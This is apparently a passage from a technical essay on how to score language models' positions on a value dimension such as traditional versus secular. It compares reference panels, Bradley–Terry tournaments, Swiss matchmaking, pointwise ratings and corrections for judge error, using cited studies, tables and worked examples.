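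The judge's question also creates a midpoint that nobody chose. If the judge really picks the closer statement, an answer counts as secular when it lies on the secular side of the midpoint between the two statements. With the traditional statement at −2 and the secular one at 2, the midpoint is 0. If the writer words the traditional statement more strongly and it moves to −4, the midpoint moves to −1. An answer at −0.5 then counts as secular instead of traditional, although neither the answer nor the secular statement has changed. By contrast, readers can at least inspect a balanced response of the kind Zhang and colleagues used.

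A reversed statement may not represent the opposite pole. Secular people may agree with the reverse of "the state should fund religious schools", but so may devout people who want their schools to be independent of the government.

Opposed references do have one advantage over an ordinary win rate, which is that a model gains little by becoming more extreme. Answers at 2 and 10, for example, are both clearly closer to a secular statement at 2 than to a traditional one at −2. The drawback is that the benchmark can't distinguish between models beyond the same pole.

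Editing the statements can also change scores. Shi and colleagues removed statements that conflicted with the dominant position in each country's sources, which raised the same Llama 3.1 base model's multiple-choice scores by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. After this filtering, a high score shows agreement with the dominant position in the chosen media, which may not match what people in the country believe.

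### Adding more references

A panel can include references at both poles and in between. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how many references a ranking of general quality needs. They calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking with one randomly chosen model as the reference, then added references one at a time until all 22 models were in use. They repeated this for 40 random orders with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

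One random reference gave an average Kendall correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking. Adding references raised the correlation and made it vary less between random orders. With all 22 references, the correlation had to be 1 because the panel contained every pair, so extra references could add at most 0.08 to the average. Replacing o3, the strongest model, with a random reference added 0.10, so avoiding a bad reference raised the correlation more than expanding from one random reference to the full panel.

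A panel also requires more comparisons. With 22 models and 750 prompts, using three of the models as references takes 45,000 comparisons, nearly three times as many as using one.

This experiment measured how well panels recover a ranking of quality. On a value dimension, the larger benefit of using several references may be that they show what kind of responses produced a score. Suppose a panel has references at −2, 0 and 2, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Model A is at 1 on every prompt and model B is at 0. Model E is at 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half.

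| Model | Against −2 | Against 0 | Against 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 73% | 27% | 65% |
| B | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| E | 63% | 50% | 37% | 50% |

The reference at 0 doesn't distinguish models B and E, which have the same average, but the outer references do. Model B usually beats the traditional reference and loses to the secular one, as expected of a consistently moderate model. Model E loses to the traditional reference on more than a third of prompts and beats the secular one just as often, which suggests that it takes strong positions in both directions.

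The average also depends on which references are in the panel. Adding a second reference at 2 lowers model B's average to 40% and model E's to 47%, so E ranks as more secular. If the added reference is at −2 instead, B averages 60% and E 53%, so B ranks as more secular. A developer who builds a panel from five popular models could easily include several with similar positions on the dimension and unintentionally give that part of it extra weight.

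Reporting the separate win rates avoids this. Readers can see the contrast between B and E whichever references the researcher adds, and can calculate an average using their own weights. For a benchmark with many models, the results table needs only three columns instead of one.

### Placing a response among texts of known intensity

The example assumes that the references' positions are known. Kim and colleagues estimate such positions in VALUEFLOW before they evaluate any model. For each value, they collect 10,000 texts and have language models rank small groups of them, mostly pairs, by how strongly they support the value. They then fit the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings:

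$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{\theta_l}}$$

Here *k* is the number of texts and *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the intensity of the text in place *j*. The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge first picks the most supportive text, then the most supportive of those that remain, and so on. The researchers put the resulting intensities on a scale from −10 to 10.

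To score a new response, a judge ranks it together with five of these texts, chosen to cover the whole scale. The judge does this three times with different texts. The intensities of the reference texts stay fixed, so the only unknown is the intensity of the response.

With references at −2, 0 and 2, a response that ranks second must lie between 0 and 2, and this ranking is most probable at about 1.1. If the response ranks first, the probability keeps rising as its intensity increases, so there is no best estimate. Kim and colleagues keep the score in such cases within or just outside the range of the reference texts. Like opposed references, the panel therefore can't measure how far a response lies beyond its most extreme reference.

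The researchers compared ranking with asking language models to rate each text directly from −10 to 10.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagree about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

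The better agreement with human labels is stronger evidence for ranking than the large fall in variance, because scores that cluster in a narrower range will vary less even if they are no more accurate. The gains in agreement are more modest, though. Models still disagreed about whether 29% of the texts supported or opposed the value, so a score near zero shouldn't carry much weight.

In a separate study with 25 people, the intensities of the reference texts differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while ratings by single language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. The agreement with human ratings gives the scale some support outside the judge, which an ordinary win rate lacks. The scale's zero point still depends partly on which texts the researchers collected and how they scaled the results, and scores for different values aren't comparable.

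Style may also remain a problem. One text in the source data reads "Myles wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game", which is very different from a chatbot's advice to a user. If a judge treats several paragraphs of polished advice as stronger support for a value than one plain sentence, every response will score too high. Adding some ordinary model responses of known intensity to the panel would help show whether this happens.

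### Comparing the references with one another

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a related method that uses whole models as references. It addresses a different problem, how to compare models that all answer a benchmark's questions correctly. The judge reads two correct solutions and decides which came from the more capable model. The references are seven or eight earlier models whose capability the researchers have already measured on harder questions.

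The method has three steps:

1. The judge compares the reference models with one another, in both orders. The researchers check how its preferences change with the known differences in capability, which gives the judge's sensitivity, *k*.
2. The judge compares each new model with every reference. If the new model wins *w* of *n* comparisons, its log-odds are log((*w* + 1) / (*n* − *w* + 1)). The added ones keep the result finite when a model wins or loses every time.
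3. Each reference gives an estimate of the new model's capability, which is the reference's own capability plus the log-odds divided by *k*. The researchers combine these estimates in a weighted average that also pulls the result towards the references' mean.

The first step corrects for a judge that responds only weakly to differences. Suppose two references are 2 units apart and the judge's log-odds between them are 1, so *k* is 0.5. A new model that beats a reference placed at 0 with log-odds of 1 is then at about 2, before any pull towards the mean. Treating the log-odds as a distance would put it at 1.

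On 16 newer models in four subject areas, the method had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assigning every new model the average capability of the references. Removing the strongest references harmed the predictions much more than removing the weakest.

The method failed when new models behaved unlike any of the references. The references for early 2025 were models from before reasoning models became common. In mathematics, the method underestimated five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge only reduced the error to 3.37. A value panel might fail in the same way if a new model expressed tradition through proverbs and family stories while all the references used religion.

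A weighted average can also conceal a model like E. With a judge sensitivity of 1, E's estimated positions from the references at −2, 0 and 2 would be about −1.5, 0 and 1.5, which average to 0. Model B would have the same average, but all three of its estimates would be 0. A researcher who adapts the method to values should therefore report how much the estimates from different references disagree.

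The first step is the harder obstacle because it requires references whose positions are already known. Capability researchers can measure these positions using difficult questions with correct answers, but no such questions exist for traditional and secular values. Comparing the references with one another would still show how far apart the judge rates them, but not where the middle lies or whether the judge's ratings are accurate. To establish those, the researcher would need people to rate the reference responses, and would have to decide whose ratings to use.

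## Tournaments and absolute scores

A tournament compares models with one another instead of with a fixed reference. With pointwise scoring, the judge rates each response on its own. Either method can save a developer from choosing a reference model, but someone still has to decide where the middle of a value dimension is.

### From all pairs to one ranking

Xu and colleagues ran a round-robin of 20 models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. It had four steps:

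1. The judge compares every pair of models on every prompt. Twenty models form 190 pairs, which gives 152,950 pairs of responses.
2. The researchers add up the judge's preferences in a win matrix, which has a row and a column for each model. They count probabilities instead of whole wins. If the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, A gets 1.5 wins and B gets 0.5.
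3. They fit the Bradley–Terry model, which means finding the strengths that make the whole matrix most probable.
4. They convert the strengths to Elo ratings, a scale known from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and rank the models.

At the best fit, the strengths predict exactly as many wins for each model as it actually got:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}W_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{N}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

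Here *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of wins of model *i* over model *j*, *N* is the number of prompts and *s* is a model's strength. The right-hand side is larger for a stronger model, so when every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks the models in the same order as their average win rates. Gao and colleagues found that the two rankings were mostly the same in their all-pairs tests. The fit matters more when models face different opponents, since a 60% win rate against weak opponents indicates less strength than 60% against strong ones.

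### How much the round-robin improved the ranking

Xu and colleagues compared their ranking and AlpacaEval's with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, with and without a correction for response length.

| Method | Spearman, no length control | Spearman, length control | Kendall, no length control | Kendall, length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 81.4% | 95.0% | 63.2% | 82.1% |
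| Round-robin | 85.4% | 96.4% | 68.4% | 86.3% |

Kendall's correlation can be converted into a count of the pairs of models that a benchmark orders differently from the human ranking. Without length control, AlpacaEval misordered 35 of the 190 pairs, and the round-robin tournament misordered 30. With length control, the counts fell to 17 and 13. The tournament therefore reduced the count by four or five pairs, while length control, which requires no extra judgments, reduced it by 17 or 18.

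Part of the benefit of length control may come from the choice of human ranking. Xu and colleagues used a version of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that already adjusts people's votes for style, so a method that also adjusts for length has an advantage in matching it.

Even the gain of four or five pairs may not come entirely from the additional opponents. AlpacaEval judges each pair of responses once, whereas the round-robin averaged four judgments, two in each order. AlpacaEval's reference, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, was also probably too strong to be very informative, since it finished second in the round-robin without length control. A single mid-ranked reference might have narrowed the gap.

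A tournament also keeps the judge's biases, since the same judge decides every match. Yi-34B came 8th in the round-robin without length control and 14th with it, while people ranked it 17th. Similarly, a judge that mistook formality for tradition would do so against every opponent.

### Placing a new model in a few matches

A full round-robin gets expensive as a leaderboard grows. Xu and colleagues' cheaper alternative, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking or Swim, borrows from binary search and from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

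1. Start the ranking with one model, chosen at random.
2. Pick a new model at random and set its number of matches to log<sub>2</sub>(*s*), rounded up, where *s* is the number of models already ranked. The minimum is one match.
3. Play the first match, on all prompts, against a random model from the ranking, and refit the Bradley–Terry strengths.
4. Play each remaining match against the model whose strength is now closest to the newcomer's, leaving out opponents it has already met, and refit after every match.
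5. Add the newcomer to the ranking and return to step 2 until no models are left.

The first match gives a rough position, and the later ones refine it against close rivals, which are the most informative opponents.

The last of 20 models to join plays five matches. The table counts one comparison per prompt for each pairing, so every figure doubles if the judge compares each pair of responses in both orders.

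| Method | Pairings for 20 models | Comparisons on 805 prompts | Comparisons to add a 21st model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 as the reference | 19 | 15,295 | 805 |
| Swim | 65 | 52,325 | 4,025 |
| Round-robin | 190 | 152,950 | 16,100 |

Xu and colleagues tested Swim on random groups of models, with 2,000 trials for each group size and no length control. Swim's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost exactly as well as the round-robin's did, and both did better than AlpacaEval at every group size. Swim uses a third as many comparisons as the round-robin, but still more than three times as many as a single reference.

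Swiss formats save less when there are few competitors. *DR-Arena* (2026), an evaluation of systems that research a question on the web, recommends about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) opponents for each of *n* systems. That would be three rounds for its six systems, but the researchers ran four to reduce the influence of the random start. Four rounds of three matches make 12 pairings, compared with 15 in a full round-robin.

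Knockouts need even fewer matches. Eight competitors produce a winner in seven, compared with 28 in a round-robin. *ArenaRL* (2026) used tournaments to rank groups of eight responses during training and gave higher rewards to the better ones. A seeded knockout led to an average win rate of 32.5%, nearly the same as the round-robin's 32.9%, while Swiss and double-elimination formats did worse. The seeding relied on comparisons with an anchor, so a reference still influenced which responses met. These results concern rewards for training, where finding the best response matters most. A knockout would suit a value dimension badly, because its later matches involve only the most extreme competitors and reveal little about those in the middle.

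A developer can also use an algorithm to choose which models to compare. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* proposes one that uses the statistical uncertainty in the models' estimated abilities to select the most valuable pairs, instead of judging every pair or picking pairs at random.

These reductions in the number of comparisons have all been measured on general quality or similar tasks. Swim should still need few comparisons to find a model's neighbours on a value dimension if each model's position in the ranking is fairly stable, but no experiment has tested this.

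### The field as a hidden reference

A plain win rate from a round-robin depends on which other models take part. Suppose models A, B and F are at 1, 0 and −1 on the traditional-versus-secular scale, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The table gives each model's average win rate on "more secular" before and after near-copies of one model are added to the tournament.

| Field | A (at 1) | B (at 0) | F (at −1) |
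|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and F | 81% | 50% | 19% |
| The same, plus two near-copies of A | 65% | 38% | 16% |
| The same, plus two near-copies of F | 84% | 62% | 35% |

Model B's responses are the same in every row, yet it looks neutral in the first, traditional in the second and secular in the third. The average of the field acts as the reference, although nobody chose it, and it shifts whenever a company enters another version of its model. Near-copies are common on real leaderboards. For example, four of the 20 models in Xu and colleagues' tournament were versions of GPT-4.

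Removing near-copies doesn't help if all the models lean the same way. With A at 3, B at 2 and F at 1, every win rate in the table stays the same. Model B still scores 50% in the first row, although its responses are now clearly secular. Model F scores 19% and looks traditional, although its responses lean secular too. This is a realistic worry because Zhang and colleagues found that the responses of 21 models varied much less in their values than people's preferences did.

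Fitted strengths depend less on which other models took part, because the fit takes the strength of the opponents into account. If one number per model predicts the result of every pairing, the fit puts A one unit above B in all three fields, apart from random error.

The strengths themselves can still shift because many programs set the average strength in the field to zero. Model B's strength is then 0 in the first field, −0.4 in the second and 0.4 in the third, so even its sign depends on the near-copies. A positive strength therefore doesn't show that a model is "secular", just as a 50% win rate doesn't show that it is "neutral".

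When one number is not enough to describe each model, the choice of entrants can also change the models' ranking. Take the two models from the earlier example about school prayer and elderly parents, one uneven across the two topics and the other steady. Suppose they enter a round-robin with a model at 0 and a model at 2. The uneven model averages 51% and the steady one 47%. If three near-copies of the model at 0 join, the order reverses, with the uneven model averaging 56% and the steady one 58%.

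In a complete round-robin, fitted strengths rank the models in the same order as average win rates, so the fit can't prevent this reversal. The researcher can reduce it by weighting model families equally instead of individual models, or by fitting a separate strength for each topic. A simple check is to leave out one family at a time and refit the strengths. If the gaps between the remaining models barely change, one strength per model is probably a fair summary.

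This check matters more for Swim than for a round-robin, because each model meets only a few opponents. If one model starts against secular opponents and another starts against traditional ones, they are compared with different references, and only the Bradley–Terry formula connects their results.

### Strengths without a zero

The predicted win rates depend only on differences between strengths, so the fixed point of the scale is arbitrary. In Xu and colleagues' table of ratings, the weakest model, Vicuna-13B, has exactly 800 points both with and without length control, which suggests that they used that model as the fixed point.

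GPT-4o's rating shows how little the absolute number means. Length control lowered it from 1325 to 1227 but raised the model from third place to first. The 98-point drop reflects only a smaller lead over Vicuna-13B. This is harmless in a quality ranking, since users mostly want to know which model is better.

Tournament scores have an arbitrary zero, which is a serious limitation on a value dimension. A tournament can establish that one model is more secular than another, and roughly by how much, but not whether either of them is secular. More prompts or a better judge would make the estimated differences more precise, but the zero would still be arbitrary.

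Researchers can set a zero point by entering a set of balanced responses as another competitor and subtracting its strength from each model's. With 20 models, this adds 20 pairings to a round-robin, or about five with Swim. The researcher still chooses the midpoint, but each model's distance from it is estimated from the whole tournament instead of one comparison. If the balanced responses turn out to be poor, the researcher can replace them without repeating the matches between models.

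### Rating one response at a time

For a pointwise score, the judge rates a single response to a prompt. Gao and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the judge's probability of giving it. A judge that put 60% on a rating of 7 and 40% on 8 produced a score of 7.4. Two good responses could therefore get slightly different scores even if their whole-number ratings would have tied.

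With absolute scoring, the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of models. For 18 models and 500 prompts, Gao and colleagues' method takes 9,000 ratings, while comparing all pairs in both orders takes 153,000 judgments. Adding a model doesn't change the earlier scores, and response order can't bias the judge because it rates each response separately.

The meaning of an absolute score depends on the scale. If a researcher asks a judge to rate responses from −10 (strongly traditional) to 10 (strongly secular), zero is whatever the judge considers neutral. In Kim and colleagues' tests, such ratings often differed in sign between language models and shifted with the wording of the prompt. Changing the judge or the wording can therefore change which responses count as neutral, much as changing the reference can.

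### How two value evaluations set their zeros

More specific instructions leave the judge less freedom. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao et al., 2026) describes a Chinese-language benchmark of 10,000 everyday dilemmas. In one, a pesticide dealer has to decide whether to abandon the highly toxic products his family has sold for three generations. The rivers are polluted and a ban is coming, but his father, customers and competitors all oppose the change.

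The evaluated model says in its own words what it would do and why. Two judge models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max, then match the answer to one or more of four prepared courses of action. Each course of action has about 13 scoring points, which cover its consequences, justification, risks, responsibilities and feasibility. The basic score is the share of these points that the answer mentions:

$$\text{Align-Score}=\frac{\text{scoring points covered}}{\text{scoring points for the option}}\times 100$$

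An answer that covers 5 of 13 points scores 38. Zero is clearly defined as covering none of the points, but it does not indicate neutrality. Two answers that recommend opposite actions could get the same basic score if each covers half the points for its own option. The score's direction comes from the weights that Hao and colleagues assign to the options, which reflect their judgement about which actions are better.

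The judge uses the prepared options and points as a guide rather than as a competing answer, but they still favour some answers. A long answer has more chances to mention the listed points, and a thoughtful reason that the annotators didn't anticipate doesn't raise the score. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored highest in every category of values and that all eight models did poorly on "Civilizational Progress", which includes benevolence and harmony. These low scores could mean that the models are weaker on those values or that the points listed for those values are harder to match.

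A score of zero is easier to interpret when the judge gives yes-or-no labels. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads (small components of a language model) linked to particular values. They suppressed those heads and had a judge, Qwen3-30B, label each response 1 if it showed the value and 0 if it didn't. The score is the share of responses labelled 1, so zero means the judge found the value in none of them.

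| Llama 3.1 8B | Honesty | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Random heads suppressed | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Heads for that value suppressed | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

These scores give both the starting point and the change. A win rate of the altered model over the original could have shown that honesty fell, but not that the original was judged honest only 61% of the time.

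The zero is meaningful for honesty because a response that repeats a popular false belief fails, whatever other models wrote. Verbosity has no such recognisable boundary, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record changes too small to alter the judge's verdict. A response could become a third shorter and still count as verbose. Ma and colleagues conclude that no small set of heads controls verbosity. The nearly constant scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit a change in length too small to alter the label.

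Traditional and secular values are closer to verbosity than to honesty. If the judge answers only "is this response secular?", devout responses score 0, and so do responses that don't address religion or tradition. It would be better to ask about each pole separately. The result might then be 30% secular, 10% traditional and 60% neither, which describes a model more fully than one win rate and doesn't change when another model joins the benchmark. The percentages would still depend on how strictly the judge defines "secular".

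### Correcting the judge's labels

A judge that mislabels responses shifts an absolute score even if it treats every model alike. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the shift with two accuracy rates. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the share of true positives that the judge labels 1, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of true negatives that it labels 0. If the true share is *θ*, the expected raw score *p* is

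$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0)$$

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of secular responses but mislabels 30% of the others as secular. A model with 20% secular responses then gets a raw score of 42%, and one with 60% gets 66%. Both models look more secular than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24. A model with no secular responses would score 30% rather than zero.

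If the two rates are known, turning the formula around recovers the true share:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the first model, this gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.2. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the rates from human-labelled responses. With 100 labelled responses of each kind and a raw score of 50%, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval about 21 points wide, however many responses the judge has rated. The interval is narrower when the researcher uses their adaptive method to decide how many responses of each kind to label.

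The correction assumes that people agree on the right label or have a rule for settling disagreements. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether an answer is factually correct, but weaker for judging whether a condolence note is secular. The correction also applies the same pair of error rates to every model. If the judge misreads one model's style more often than another's, the researcher would need labelled responses from each model to estimate separate rates.

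### Pointwise and pairwise judging at equal cost

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on general quality. For the same number of judgments, pointwise scores agreed with Chatbot Arena slightly better than pairwise comparisons when the judge was strong, but considerably worse when it was weaker. The table shows Spearman correlations on Arena-Hard prompts when the pairwise method uses its full set of comparisons, which takes 17 times as many judgments as the pointwise method. The middle column uses the same ratings as the first, but counts a win whenever one model's response to a prompt is rated higher than another's.

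| Judge | Average rating | Ratings turned into wins | All pairs judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.946 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.917 | 0.882 | 0.810 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.866 | 0.674 | 0.841 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.674 | 0.269 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.686 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.174 | 0.523 | 0.666 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, a simple average of ratings did better than all 153,000 comparisons. On AlpacaEval's prompts, using all pairs did better (0.884 versus 0.854), so the advantage is small and depends on the prompts. The judge's general ability is also an imperfect guide to which method works better. GPT-4o-mini did clearly better with ratings on both sets of prompts, while the capable Llama-3.1-70B did much better with pairs.

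Weak judges often failed because they gave most responses nearly the same rating. The models' average ratings then differ so little that a few unusual prompts can outweigh the differences. When the ratings are converted to wins, a lead of 0.1 on one prompt counts as much as a lead of 3 on another. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, this raised the correlation from 0.560 to 0.884 without any new judgments, though on Arena-Hard it helped only the two Llama judges.

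On a value benchmark, that repair makes the score depend again on which models are compared and removes its zero point, because it converts ratings into wins over other models. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the conversion may create new intransitive preferences. It can't produce a cycle on a single prompt, because the ratings already order the models, but averaging the wins across prompts can.

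Models of similar strength are hard to rank with either method. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, agreement with people fell by 25 points when Gao and colleagues kept only pairs of models within about 40 Chatbot Arena points of each other. Agreement fell for both ratings and comparisons, so this result is no reason to prefer either.

Gao and colleagues found that ratings had an advantage when the judges were strong, but this may not carry over from quality to values. When Kim and colleagues had judges assess how strongly texts supported a value, rankings matched people's judgments better than direct ratings did.
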